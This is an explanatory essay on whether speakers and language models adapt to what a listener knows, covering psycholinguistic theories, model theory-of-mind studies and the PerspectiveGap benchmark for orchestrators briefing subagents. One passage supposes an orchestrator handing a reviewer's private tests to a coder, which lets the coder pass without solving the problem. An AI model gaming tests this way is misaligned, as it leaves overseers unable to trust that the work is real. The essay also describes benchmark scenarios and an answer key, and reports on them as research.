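Horton and Keysar proposed that speakers first plan an utterance from their own point of view, then check and repair it if they have time. This fits their result with hurried speakers. In a passage that Hochstein and Barner quote, Keysar later went further and wrote that considering the other person's mental state "is not done systematically". On this view, people usually seem considerate because they and their listeners happen to know the same things.

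The account has trouble explaining why about half of Hochstein and Barner's participants, who were under no pressure and had all the time they needed, still said "the monkey" when first mentioning it to a newcomer. It also has trouble explaining Wardlow Lane and colleagues' result, because an instruction to conceal something should make speakers check their words more carefully.

**Simultaneous weighing of cues.** On another account, people use both their own view and the shared view from the start, giving each some weight. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) modeled this mathematically for listeners in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*. Their model has much the same form as Camerer and colleagues' equation. It puts part of the weight on everything the listener can see and the rest on only what both people can see.

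Two experiments that seemed to conflict can be reconciled if listeners weigh their own view together with the view they share with the speaker. In one, listeners hearing "the small candle" were drawn to a tiny candle that the speaker couldn't see. On this account, their own view had a strong pull because the hidden candle matched the words best. In the other experiment, listeners used the shared view almost immediately. There the words matched two visible objects equally well, so even a moderate weight on the shared view could decide between them. Listeners could therefore look egocentric in one experiment and considerate in the other while thinking the same way in both.

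A weighing account can also partly explain the effect of the conceal instruction. Mentioning the hidden object draws attention to it, which could increase its influence on what the speaker says. But a model with adjustable weights can fit many results after the fact, so to test it, researchers have to predict beforehand which situations will shift the weights.

Horton and Gerrig's *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* (2005) argues that speakers can rely on ordinary memory, without a special record of what they share with whom. Seeing or thinking of a person calls up memories connected with that person, and speakers tend to assume the person knows the facts that come to mind most readily. They are usually right, but a speaker can associate a fact with someone who doesn't know it.

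Horton and Gerrig examined 40 recorded phone calls between friends and relatives and found the kinds of errors that should be common when several people are closely connected in a speaker's memory. One caller says she has told her friend about the shampoo, then wonders aloud whether she has, and the friend replies, "What shampoo no". People also forgot which friend had told them some piece of news. The recordings can't show what speakers were thinking, and Horton and Gerrig acknowledge that a fluent remark might follow either automatic recall or several seconds of planning.

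Experiments add some support. The Edinburgh guide describes work by Horton in which people more readily produced words they had learned to associate with a particular partner. In a later study by Horton and Spieler, younger speakers gave shorter descriptions to partners who already knew the pictures. Older speakers, whose memory for such details is often poorer, adapted less.

The memory account separates two errors that the other explanations tend to treat as one. A speaker can misjudge what the listener knows, or judge it correctly and still choose words that don't identify the thing. In Horton and Gerrig's example, a speaker mentions someone called Jessica. If the listener asks "Who is Jessica?", the speaker was wrong to assume the listener knew her. If the listener asks "Which Jessica do you mean?", the speaker was right about that but didn't make clear which Jessica was meant. When Hochstein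 and Barner reminded speakers that the newcomer didn't know which animal they had picked, many still said "the monkey". The reminder had enabled those speakers to judge the newcomer's knowledge correctly, so they probably went wrong in choosing their words.

Some apparent failures may also be a reasonable way of sharing the work. In *Let's you do that* (Bard, Anderson and colleagues, 2007), instructors guided a follower along a map route while a display showed where the follower was looking. A gaze in the wrong place was an easy sign of misunderstanding, but the instructors habitually relied on what the follower said, even though it was vague and often wrong. Bard and colleagues concluded that people have limited capacity to track a listener's knowledge, so they leave it to the listener to speak up. This works tolerably well in conversation, where the listener can do so.

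### A writer who gets no feedback

These explanations lead to different expectations about a person who writes one set of instructions and hears nothing until the work is over.

If people start from their own view and adjust later, their first drafts should be full of private shorthand, and revision should remove much of it. They should communicate better in writing than in speech, because writers can take as long as they need. Deadlines and distractions should make their instructions worse. But writers still have to notice the problem, and someone with only one bug in mind won't see that "the log-out bug" is ambiguous by rereading it. Kruger and colleagues' exercise of reading a message in the wrong tone suggests that deliberately looking for another meaning is a more useful way to revise.

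If the weighing account is right, extra time helps only if it changes what the writer pays attention to. A long investigation makes the writer's own knowledge more prominent, so instructions could get worse as the writer learns more. Concrete evidence of what the reader has seen should help more than a general reminder that the reader is new. The account also predicts that a list of things to leave out could make the writer more likely to include them.

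According to the memory account, the risk is greatest when a writer deals with several readers. A writer who has explained a rule to one colleague may later feel that the whole team knows it, particularly if they all work on the same project. Keeping a written record of who received what should prevent this, and giving each reader a clearly separate job should make it less likely. The memory account gives less reason to expect trouble with a single reader the writer has never dealt with, because the writer has few misleading associations with that person.

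Writers who are used to sharing the work of communication with listeners should write too tersely out of habit, as if they were speaking. They may know that the reader lacks some information but expect to be asked for it. If so, making it obvious that the reader can't ask should be enough to get them to write fuller instructions. The letters in Hochstein and Barner's study fit this prediction, since the friend was plainly absent, but they also fit the idea that writing gives people time to adjust.

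Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying one condition at a time: how long the writer has to revise, how much evidence the writer has about what the reader has seen, how many readers there are, and whether the reader can ask questions. The same changes are easy to make in experiments on language models.

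## Whether language models adapt to what a listener knows

Language models write differently when a prompt describes the reader. They do worse when they must infer what someone knows from events. Many can correctly say that a person lacks a fact, but then talk or act as if the person knew it. Newer models make these mistakes much less often than models from 2024. Most of the evidence comes from picture descriptions, short stories and games, so it covers skills that a good brief requires but is limited evidence about briefs themselves.

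### When the prompt describes the reader

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues adapted Isaacs and Clark's New York experiment for language models in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* (2025). In their first experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 described photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. The user's message said the user either lived and worked in that city or lived in an isolated region outside the US and had never been abroad. The table gives the average number of words in descriptions for a local, then for an outsider.

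| What the user asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | 75 → 88 | 126 → 165 | 51 → 64 |
| A description to remember and retell | 94 → 110 | 202 → 244 | 61 → 79 |
| A description to draw from | 159 → 161 | 284 → 295 | 120 → 123 |

Outsiders also got fewer proper names. When the user wanted something to retell, names made up 4.4 percent of GPT-4o's words for locals and 0.3 percent for outsiders. Isaacs and Clark found the same pattern in people. When the user wanted to draw the building, the descriptions for locals and outsiders were almost the same length, which makes sense because anyone drawing a building needs its details whether or not they know its name. GPT-4o adjusted in the right direction but may not have adjusted enough, because the researchers counted words and names without testing whether an outsider could recognize the landmark from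 the description.

Human partners also shorten their descriptions as they settle on names for things. Ryskin and colleagues tested models for this in three-turn conversations that repeated the same pictures in a new order each turn. The second experiment used a row of five pictures, and the third used a grid of sixteen. With five pictures and user messages that got shorter, GPT-4o's second answer was about 40 words shorter than its first, and GPT-4-turbo's was 68 words shorter. When the user's messages stayed the same length, GPT-4-turbo's answer shrank by only 34 words and GPT-4o's did not measurably shrink. With sixteen pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was 34 words longer than its first.

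The models were therefore partly matching the length of the user's messages. Some of the shortening may also have come from the questions themselves. The user first asked what each picture showed, but in the last of the shrinking messages asked only whether the order had changed, which needs a shorter answer. A model could respond in both ways without tracking what its reader has learned. If briefs work the same way, an orchestrator with a terse user might write terse briefs, whatever the subagent needs.

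### Why a described reader is an easier test

A user who writes "I have never been abroad" has largely told the model how much the reader knows. The model only has to match that description to a way of writing, and its training text contains many explanations for newcomers.

An orchestrator that briefs a fresh subagent about the log-out bug has to recognize that the subagent has not seen the conversation, identify which of its own facts came from that conversation, and notice that the phrase "the log-out bug" depends on them. Including "subagents start with no context" in the system prompt handles only the first step.

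In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to tell a model what its listener knows. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade a simple program to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The program lacked four facts about the proposals. Two of those facts would lead it to choose o3's proposal, but all four would lead it to choose a different one. In one condition o3 could see what the program knew and valued, and in the other it had to ask.

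With that information on display, o3 succeeded in 65 percent of games. When it had to ask, it succeeded in 6 percent, no better than chance. The display did not help people playing the same game, who succeeded in 22 percent of games with it and 29 percent without it. When the information was hidden, o3 lost largely because it told too much. It asked about the information 4.7 times per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but then gave away an average of 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people.

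Persuasion differs from briefing, and the program was unusually unhelpful because it never volunteered anything. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 may have struggled with planning several steps ahead rather than with understanding what the program knew. A fresh subagent is harder to write for than the program in that an orchestrator usually can't question it first, but easier in that the orchestrator can often tell exactly what the subagent will start with.

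### Saying what someone knows and acting on it

A model may identify what information someone lacks and still not act on it, like Hochstein and Barner's speakers who said "the monkey" despite a reminder. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 very short stories, to look for this gap. In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answered three questions about each story, in this case whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying was reasonable. A later version of the study added GPT-5.

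| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o's score of 15 percent means that it repeatedly made the same mistake, judging people like Mary by facts that only a reader of the story knows.

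A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Putting the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy then rose from 67 to 97 percent on what the character would do and from 25 to 84 percent on whether that behavior was reasonable, though GPT-4o still reached only 42 percent on the latter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently could work out what Mary knew, but often didn't use it unless that answer was in the prompt.

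Models can also recognize a poor choice of words yet make it themselves. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM Judge?* (2026), Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models as writers and as judges on matching versions of three tasks. Only three of the models did the first task, in which the writer had to reject a false assumption in a political question and the judge had to say whether somebody else's answer had rejected it. The second task was to choose between "the" and "a", or "both" and "all", to suit a short story. In the third, the writer supplied a missing word that made a conclusion follow from its premises, and the judge said whether a finished conclusion followed.

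| Task | Model | Correct as judge | Correct as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions | Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% |
| False assumptions | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
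| "The" or "a", "both" or "all" | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Deduction | LLaMA-8B | 51% | 3% |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% |
| Deduction | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these gaps come from the format of the test. Judges in the deduction task answer true or false, so LLaMA-8B's 51 percent is no better than guessing. Judges in the false-assumption task chose among three labels, so Mistral-7B's 38 percent is not much better than guessing. The task of choosing small words is the fairest comparison because writers and judges both had two options. On that task, most of the smaller models did better as judges, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as writers. GPT-4o also did slightly better as a writer on another set of questions with false assumptions, scoring 84 percent as a writer and 78 percent as a judge.

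Judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict writing it correctly. In the small-words task, GPT-4o wrote the right word for 64 percent of the items it had judged correctly, but for all of those it had judged wrongly. When the models made mistakes, they usually wrote "a" where "the" was right. This is the reverse of the mistake Hochstein and Barner saw, and it doesn't look like assuming too much shared knowledge. The task didn't involve private knowledge, since writer and reader had the same story, but the mismatch between judging and writing suggests that a model's skill at criticizing briefs is weak evidence of its skill at writing them.

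### How far the gap has closed

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a game where they had to act on what others knew. The model reads who was in a room while objects moved between containers. A player, often the model's teammate, must then name the contents of one container for a point. The model can tell the teammate what is there but loses half a point for doing so, so it should tell them only if their belief is out of date.

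Without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at judging what a teammate knew, while the most recent models did about as well as ten human players. When models could reason in writing first, even older ones did well, and the best were nearly perfect. Reasoning helped most by stopping models from telling other players things unnecessarily. Without it, they tended to tell a teammate who already had the right answer, or even an opponent.

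Ackerman also compared how well models state a teammate's beliefs with how well they act on them, using models that had at least partly succeeded without reasoning. When asked directly what a teammate wrongly believed, the models were right 99.7 percent of the time. In the game, they chose the right action in only 64 percent of cases, some involving true beliefs and others false ones. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the direct question covered only false beliefs and many of the wrong actions involved teammates whose beliefs were true.

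When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the share of correct actions rose from 64 to 97 percent. The rules and scoring stayed the same, so the main difficulty was working out who knew what. An explicit list of what a subagent will see might therefore help an orchestrator more than a reminder that the subagent starts fresh.

The models had the most trouble recognizing what they themselves didn't know. If a model's character left the room while others stayed, the contents could have changed without its knowing. No model did much better than chance in these cases without reasoning, though some did as well as people once they could reason. An orchestrator faces a similar problem when its brief describes a file that a subagent may have changed since the orchestrator read it.

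More recently, models that work with images have shown a large gap between reporting what someone else can see and acting on it. In the Director Task, a partition hides one block from a director, who asks for something like the largest block. The right choice is the largest one the director can see. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 correctly said which blocks the director could see in 11 of 12 scenes but chose the right block in only 1. In 9 scenes it chose the hidden block. The test was small, and the model was following an instruction rather than writing one.

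The way researchers question models may account for part of such a gap. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which nine models made the correct move 12 percent of the time on average. The average rose to 59 percent when the researchers first asked which blocks the director could see. Asking about the reader's view can thus change the behavior that the question is meant to explain, so a fair test also needs a condition without the question.

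### Keeping a known fact out of the message

A writer has to recognize what a reader doesn't know and sometimes also set aside its own knowledge, for example when an orchestrator wants an independent check of a repair.

GPT-5 often failed to account for what the characters in *SimpleToM* knew when it predicted what they would do, but it succeeded in a task about a girl whose violin someone had moved. Yongsatianchot reported this in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. GPT-5 gave about a 100 percent chance that the girl would first look where she had left the violin, whether or not the prompt included its new location. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse, often because they estimated where the violin could be instead of where the girl would look.

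Many models also have trouble speaking as someone who lacks a fact. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters in 480 short scenes. In one, the model's character, who doesn't know Spanish, overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what they said. The model can read the Spanish, but the prompt lists the languages the character knows, so the right reply is that the character couldn't understand them.

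To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave each scene a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place:

net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact − share that mention its twin's

If models ignored the hidden fact, both shares would be about equal and net use would be zero. Across 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Ten of the 11 could say in at least 87 percent of scenes that the character did not understand the foreign speech, but their net use in those scenes was still 68 points. One reply added "Something about the parking lot, though" after saying that the character couldn't understand a word.

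The same thing happened with private messages and with actions the character couldn't see. It also affected what characters did. When they chose between two places to search, switching the hidden fact from the first place to the second raised the share choosing the second by 49 to 63 percentage points.

Most proprietary models did far better. Net use never exceeded 1 point in the main tests for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, stayed below 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and reached 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them still used facts the character was allowed to know in about 99 percent of replies, so they weren't just refusing to say anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with net use of 26 points for foreign speech when the prompt only listed the character's languages, though a higher reasoning setting cut this to 3.

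The good results sometimes depended on how the prompt was laid out. In one format, the net use of unheard speech by Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, was zero. It rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt laid out the state of the scene. Combining several such changes raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other proprietary models stayed at or below 1. An orchestrator that keeps a secret in one test may therefore not keep it in a system that formats its prompts differently.

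Zhang tried several remedies. Adding a sentence that the character didn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 open-weight models still had net use between 39 and 69. Asking a model to list what the character could perceive before answering cut net use by about 65 percent on average. This worked when the list was accurate, but some models wrongly included the hidden fact. Written reasoning hardly helped with foreign speech. It lowered net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points, but nearly all of the reduction came from one model.

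Rewriting the scene so that the model saw only what its character could see did work. For instance, a hidden action became "Alex appears to put something away." Averaged over the four kinds of hidden information, this reduced net use from 61 points to zero and didn't make models less willing to mention permitted facts. Deleting the event completely also stopped the leaks, but then the character usually failed to mention even the part it could have observed.

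### What might cause these errors

A likely cause is that a language model computes each word from everything in its context. An orchestrator that has spent an hour on the cookie code can't set aside what it learned when it rereads its brief. Zhang's experiments test part of this idea. When meaningless noise replaced the overheard speech, models named the hidden fact in only 0.3 percent of replies, so they had been getting it from the context rather than guessing.

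Every model in the study had the forbidden fact in its context, but net use for unheard speech was zero for GPT-6 Sol and 78 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Having a fact in the context makes a leak possible, but something else, probably training, determines whether it happens. Ackerman's results also suggest that the amount of text matters less than what the model has to keep track of. Models acting without written reasoning made more mistakes when the story had extra changes in who knew what, but extra events made little consistent difference.

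These experiments concern facts a speaker should leave out, but the same cause could also make an orchestrator leave out too much. After an hour of work, "the log-out bug" may be the most common name for the problem in the orchestrator's context, and so the easiest phrase to produce. None of the experiments tested this. Zhang also looked only at the text models wrote, so it is unknown whether a hidden fact has a stronger influence inside models that leak it than inside models that don't.

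Chat training could be another cause. A user in a chat has seen the whole conversation, so a model that learns mainly from chats gets little practice writing for someone who hasn't. Even the outsider in Ryskin and colleagues' experiments was the user, who had seen every earlier answer in the three-turn experiments. This explanation is plausible but untested here, because nobody compared the same model before and after chat training.

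Zhang suggests that fiction may have a related effect. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what the characters fail to notice, so models may learn to continue a scene from the point of view of someone who knows everything. When Zhang asked models to write the line as the scene's author instead of playing the character, net use was only 6 points lower. That fits the suggestion but doesn't show that training on fiction caused the leaks.

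Training may also rarely penalize a brief that fails later. A model can learn to produce text that looks right to its grader, while the damage from an omitted fact appears only after another instance has done the work. In the nearest test, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained models to describe objects in images. The reward came from models of listeners, including one that estimated where a listener would look while hearing the description. This training made the descriptions better at identifying the right object.

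Feedback from a listener, even a simulated one, can improve a speaker. This doesn't show that orchestrators write poor briefs because they lack feedback. Describing a visible object is also much simpler than deciding what a subagent needs to know about an hour's work. With several subagents, the orchestrator must also decide which one needs which fact, which the PerspectiveGap benchmark tests directly. A more decisive experiment would train an orchestrator on whether its subagents succeed, then check whether it writes better briefs for new jobs and new subagents.

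## Deciding which subagent needs which fact

An orchestrator with several subagents has to decide which facts to give each one. In the log-out case, the subagent that makes the repair and the one that checks it both need to know about the ban on interface changes. The checker is better off without the first subagent's opinion of its own work. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of decision and ran 33 commercial models on it. No other benchmark comes as close to testing what an orchestrator thinks each subagent needs.

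### A scenario and its answer key

The benchmark has 110 scenarios from fields such as software, medicine, law and engineering. Each scenario lists two to six subagents with their roles, such as coder or reviewer, and 7 to 13 fragments of text in shuffled order. The model under test acts as the orchestrator and decides which fragments go into which brief. Sun and colleagues wrote the answer key using what they call the need-only rule, which gives each role exactly the fragments it needs for its stated job. They tell the model to give each agent "only the information that agent needs to do its job".

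Every scenario includes one distractor, a fragment of general advice about writing prompts. It may help the orchestrator as it writes, but it is useless to a subagent that is looking for bugs or reviewing a contract. The researchers used three such texts, according to Bud Ecosystem's *Dataset Card for PerspectiveGap*, which copies their own description of the data.

EvalScope's *PerspectiveGap Prompt Writing*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolkit, includes a scenario about a bug bounty, a contest that rewards people for finding security flaws. The "coder" looks for flaws in a blockchain project, and the reviewer judges whether each one counts.

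| Fragment | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What the contest is and where to find its rules | needs it | needs it |
| Find a vulnerability and write it up | needs it | |
| The project has run for years, so look for flaws that aren't obvious | needs it | |
| Send each flaw to a fresh reviewer, then carry out the reviewer's steps | needs it | |
| Audit the report you receive | | needs it |
| A checklist for judging a report | | needs it |
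| Distractor: how to write clear prompts for Claude | | |

Every scenario comes in two formats. In role-fragment assignment, the model only lists fragment numbers for each role. EvalScope's *PerspectiveGap Role Assignment* shows that the correct answer to the bug-bounty scenario is four numbers for the coder and three for the reviewer. In free-form prompt writing, the model writes the actual briefs. Sun and colleagues used both formats to find models that can identify what a role needs but don't act on it when they write. Gu and colleagues looked for a similar gap in *SimpleToM*.

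The writing format is narrower than its name suggests, because a model can do well without being able to explain an hour's investigation in its own words. The instructions allow brief connecting text between the supplied fragments, so a good answer consists mostly of those fragments in the right places.

Each scenario follows one of ten team layouts. Every layout has at least one loop in which one subagent produces something, another criticizes it and the first revises it. Sun and colleagues favor loops because an orchestrator writes each brief once and the team can then use it for many rounds. A mistake in the brief could therefore affect every round. The layouts don't cover deep hierarchies, in which subagents brief subagents of their own.

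### How the scores work

The unit of scoring is a placement, meaning one fragment in one role's brief. The contest background in the table above therefore counts as two required placements, one for each role.

Suppose a scenario has ten required placements, and an orchestrator makes nine of them but also adds two fragments to briefs where they don't belong.

| Measure | How Sun and colleagues calculate it | Result here |
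|---|---|---|
| Strict pass | 1 if there are no omissions and no extras, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Net match | (correct − extra − omitted) ÷ required, with a minimum of 0 | (9 − 2 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Required coverage | correct ÷ required | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 |
| Boundary precision | correct ÷ (correct + extra) | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 |
| Overall leakage | extra placements per scenario | 2, or 200% |

Distractor leakage counts only the extra placements that involve the distractor. Both leakage figures can exceed 100 percent because a fragment that leaks into three briefs counts three times. For whole test runs, Sun and colleagues average net match over the model's answers, but they pool all placements before calculating coverage and precision.

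Precision and net match prevent a model from scoring well by giving every subagent every fragment. In the bug-bounty scenario, this strategy would produce seven correct placements and seven extras, so coverage would be perfect, but precision would be 0.5 and net match would be zero. Sun and colleagues tested it on the whole benchmark, and it never earned a strict pass. An orchestrator that forked every subagent, giving each one all the fragments, would fail in the same way, even though no subagent would be missing information.

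Strict pass is the main measure, and it is harsh. If an orchestrator makes 12 independent decisions and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it has a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) of getting all 12 right. Real scenarios involve more decisions, because each fragment could go to each role. The bug-bounty scenario has 14 possible placements, and one of the five-role scenarios has 65. At 95 percent accuracy, an orchestrator would get all 65 right less than 4 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions aren't independent or equally hard, but it shows how an orchestrator can make few mistakes and still have a low pass rate.

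In the assignment format, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same net match, 85.4 percent, but DeepSeek earned a strict pass in 37 percent of its answers and Opus in only 18 percent. Opus must therefore have spread its mistakes over more scenarios. Its individual placements were about as good as DeepSeek's, so Sun and colleagues' description of it as notably weak at this task, given how well it codes, is true only of perfect answers.

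Sun and colleagues defend the strict measure by showing that it rises with net match. Across 27 models, the correlation was 0.74. It rose to 0.94 when they fitted a curve with five powers of net match instead of a straight line, but adding terms to a curve never makes the fit worse.

### The results

The researchers ran each scenario in both formats with two shuffles, for a total of 14,520 answers. On average, the models earned a strict pass 17.2 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did far better than the rest, at 62.0 percent. The table shows nine of the 33 models. Its last two columns show how many times per 100 scenarios each model put the distractor in a brief.

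| Model | Pass rate, assignment | Pass rate, writing | Combined | Distractor leaks, assignment | Distractor leaks, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% | 99 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 42 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 38 | 65 |
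| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 24 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 25.5% | 15.7% | 84 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 73 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% | 47 | 175 |

GPT-5.4 fits the idea that a model can be better at assigning facts than at writing briefs. It put the distractor in a brief about once in every two scenarios when it only had to list fragments, and more than three times as often when it wrote the briefs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the distractor much less when they wrote the briefs. Of the 33 models, 19 had a higher pass rate for assignment and 14 for writing. Sieker and Zarrieß found similarly mixed results when they compared models as judges and as writers, so a model's list of which subagent needs which fact is an unreliable guide to the briefs it will write.

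In the assignment format, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on both coverage and precision, yet it failed almost half the scenarios. It leaked more fragments than Claude Fable 5 (49 versus 39.5 per 100 scenarios) but passed more often, because its leaks were concentrated in fewer scenarios.

The two models also leaked different information. Nearly all of Fable's leaks were of the distractor, and it gave one role's information to another only about once per 100 scenarios. GPT-5.5 almost always recognized the distractor but gave one role's information to another about 47 times per 100 scenarios. A developer worried about a subagent seeing something it shouldn't might therefore prefer Fable, even though its combined pass rate was only half of GPT-5.5's.

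Leakage averaged 218 extra placements per 100 scenarios across all 33 models. The average would be roughly 160 without GPT-5.4 nano, a very weak model whose coverage and precision imply around 20 extra placements per scenario.

These scores cover models available by July 2026. The researchers' public table, the *PerspectiveGap Leaderboard*, lists 27 models, and their revised paper covers 33. Neither includes Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, or GPT-6 and its successors. Newer models may well do better. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, almost never used forbidden knowledge in the role-playing experiments described earlier. But later releases did not always score higher on this benchmark. Both of the larger GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7.

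### Where the briefs went wrong

Sun and colleagues sorted the errors into several kinds, using the 27 models of their first round for the rates they give.

A model that passes on the distractor, the tip about writing prompts, may be misjudging its readers by assuming that what helps it will help them too. It may also simply tend to keep whatever the user supplied. The test can't separate these explanations.

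An orchestrator can do harm by giving one subagent information meant for another. Suppose a reviewer holds private tests that will decide whether a program works. If the orchestrator puts them in the coder's brief, the coder can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Besides taking up the coder's attention, the tests would then no longer show whether the program works. Sun and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happened.

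**Models sometimes confuse which subagents own which file.** In one layout, one pair of subagents writes a plan in PLAN.md and another pair writes the solution in SOLUTION.md. The two sets of instructions for handing over the files are worded almost identically. Models sent these instructions to roles that shouldn't have them in 24 and 27 percent of possible cases, and left them out of 8 and 10 percent of the briefs that needed them. In a variant with several candidates working in parallel, models sent the instructions to the wrong roles less often (1 and 8 percent) but left them out more often (10 and 17 percent).

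**Dropping shared background.** Several roles usually need the fragment that explains what the project is about. Depending on the layout, models omitted it from 12 to 39 percent of briefs for subagents that produce something and from 17 to 45 percent of briefs for reviewers. The omission rate was higher for reviewers in nine of the ten layouts. Models may tend to give each fragment only to the role it most obviously concerns. In the log-out case, a model making this error would tell the repairer that users lose their sessions at random but not tell the checker, who could then judge only whether the new code looked sound.

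Some orchestrators put the instruction to read a file inside that file. The subagent sees the instruction only after opening the file, when it no longer needs it. This is an unusually clear example of failing to take the reader's point of view, because the orchestrator can see all the text at once and would not notice anything missing.

Sun and colleagues put needless prohibitions in the same group. An orchestrator sometimes forbids an action so remote from the job that the subagent would never have thought of it, and the ban brings it to mind. The ban on changing the public interface is not needless, because a repair could easily involve such a change. The researchers give no rates for either error.

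### Attempts to raise the scores

The researchers also tried giving models worked examples, a chance to plan and more time to reason. Most of these trials used only two or three models, so they are more useful for ruling out an easy fix than for measuring how much each method helps.

GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote briefs after seeing one or two worked examples whose roles and content differed from the test scenario's. One example raised Gemini's pass rate by 80 percentage points on a two-role layout and by 30 points on a three-role layout. On a five-role layout, Gemini gained little or nothing, even with a second example. The other two models never earned a strict pass, with or without examples, and they leaked more after seeing them. Each comparison covered only ten versions of one layout.

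**A scratchpad.** The same three models first listed which fragments each subagent needed and why, in a block that the researchers removed before scoring.

| Model | Pass rate without → with scratchpad | Distractor leakage without → with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% → 2.7% | 17.3% → 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.8% → 0.0% | 42.7% → 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.8% → 0.0% | 44.5% → 83.6% |

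Gemini almost stopped leaking the distractor but still passed no scenario, so its other errors must have been enough to fail it every time. The other two models leaked the distractor more often with the list. Ackerman's models did much better when they could reason before acting, but the models here are small and their task is longer, and a list that puts the distractor under "needed" will make the brief worse. The pass rates are also noisy. Haiku scored 2.7 percent here without a scratchpad, but 8.2 percent in the main results for the same format.

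GPT-5.5 passed 53 percent of 30 scenarios at low reasoning effort, 63 percent at medium and 53 percent at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 0, 17 and 7 percent at the same levels. A difference of ten points is only three scenarios, too few to establish that medium effort is best. Sonnet's distractor leaks rose from 23 to 40 percent between low and high effort, and GPT-5.5 leaked more at high effort than at medium.

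Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did the assignment task with zero to three distractors. Leakage rose sharply with the first distractor and kept rising, to an average of 122 extra placements per 100 scenarios with three. Some increase is inevitable, since each distractor is another thing to misplace. A real orchestrator's context contains far more than three pieces of text that no subagent needs, although many of them look less like useful advice than the distractors do.

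### How much a failed scenario proves

A strict fail means the model's answer differed from the researchers' answer key. Sun and colleagues decided which subagent needed which fact, and all five checked the assignments for consistency. They did not measure whether outsiders would agree.

Some of these choices are debatable. In the bug-bounty scenario, only the coder gets the advice that the project has run for years and that valuable flaws are seldom obvious. The same advice could help a reviewer recognize a weak report, though the reviewer's checklist may already cover the point. In another scenario, a theorist and a coder work on a mathematical problem, each with a reviewer. The theory reviewer does get the theorist's set of tools, so that it can judge the analysis. The dispatcher that coordinates the team gets only its dispatch rule, with no background on the problem. The researchers justify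 this by pointing to the dispatcher's job description, which excludes modeling, coding and reviewing. Someone else might include the background so that the dispatcher could notice if the work strayed from the problem.

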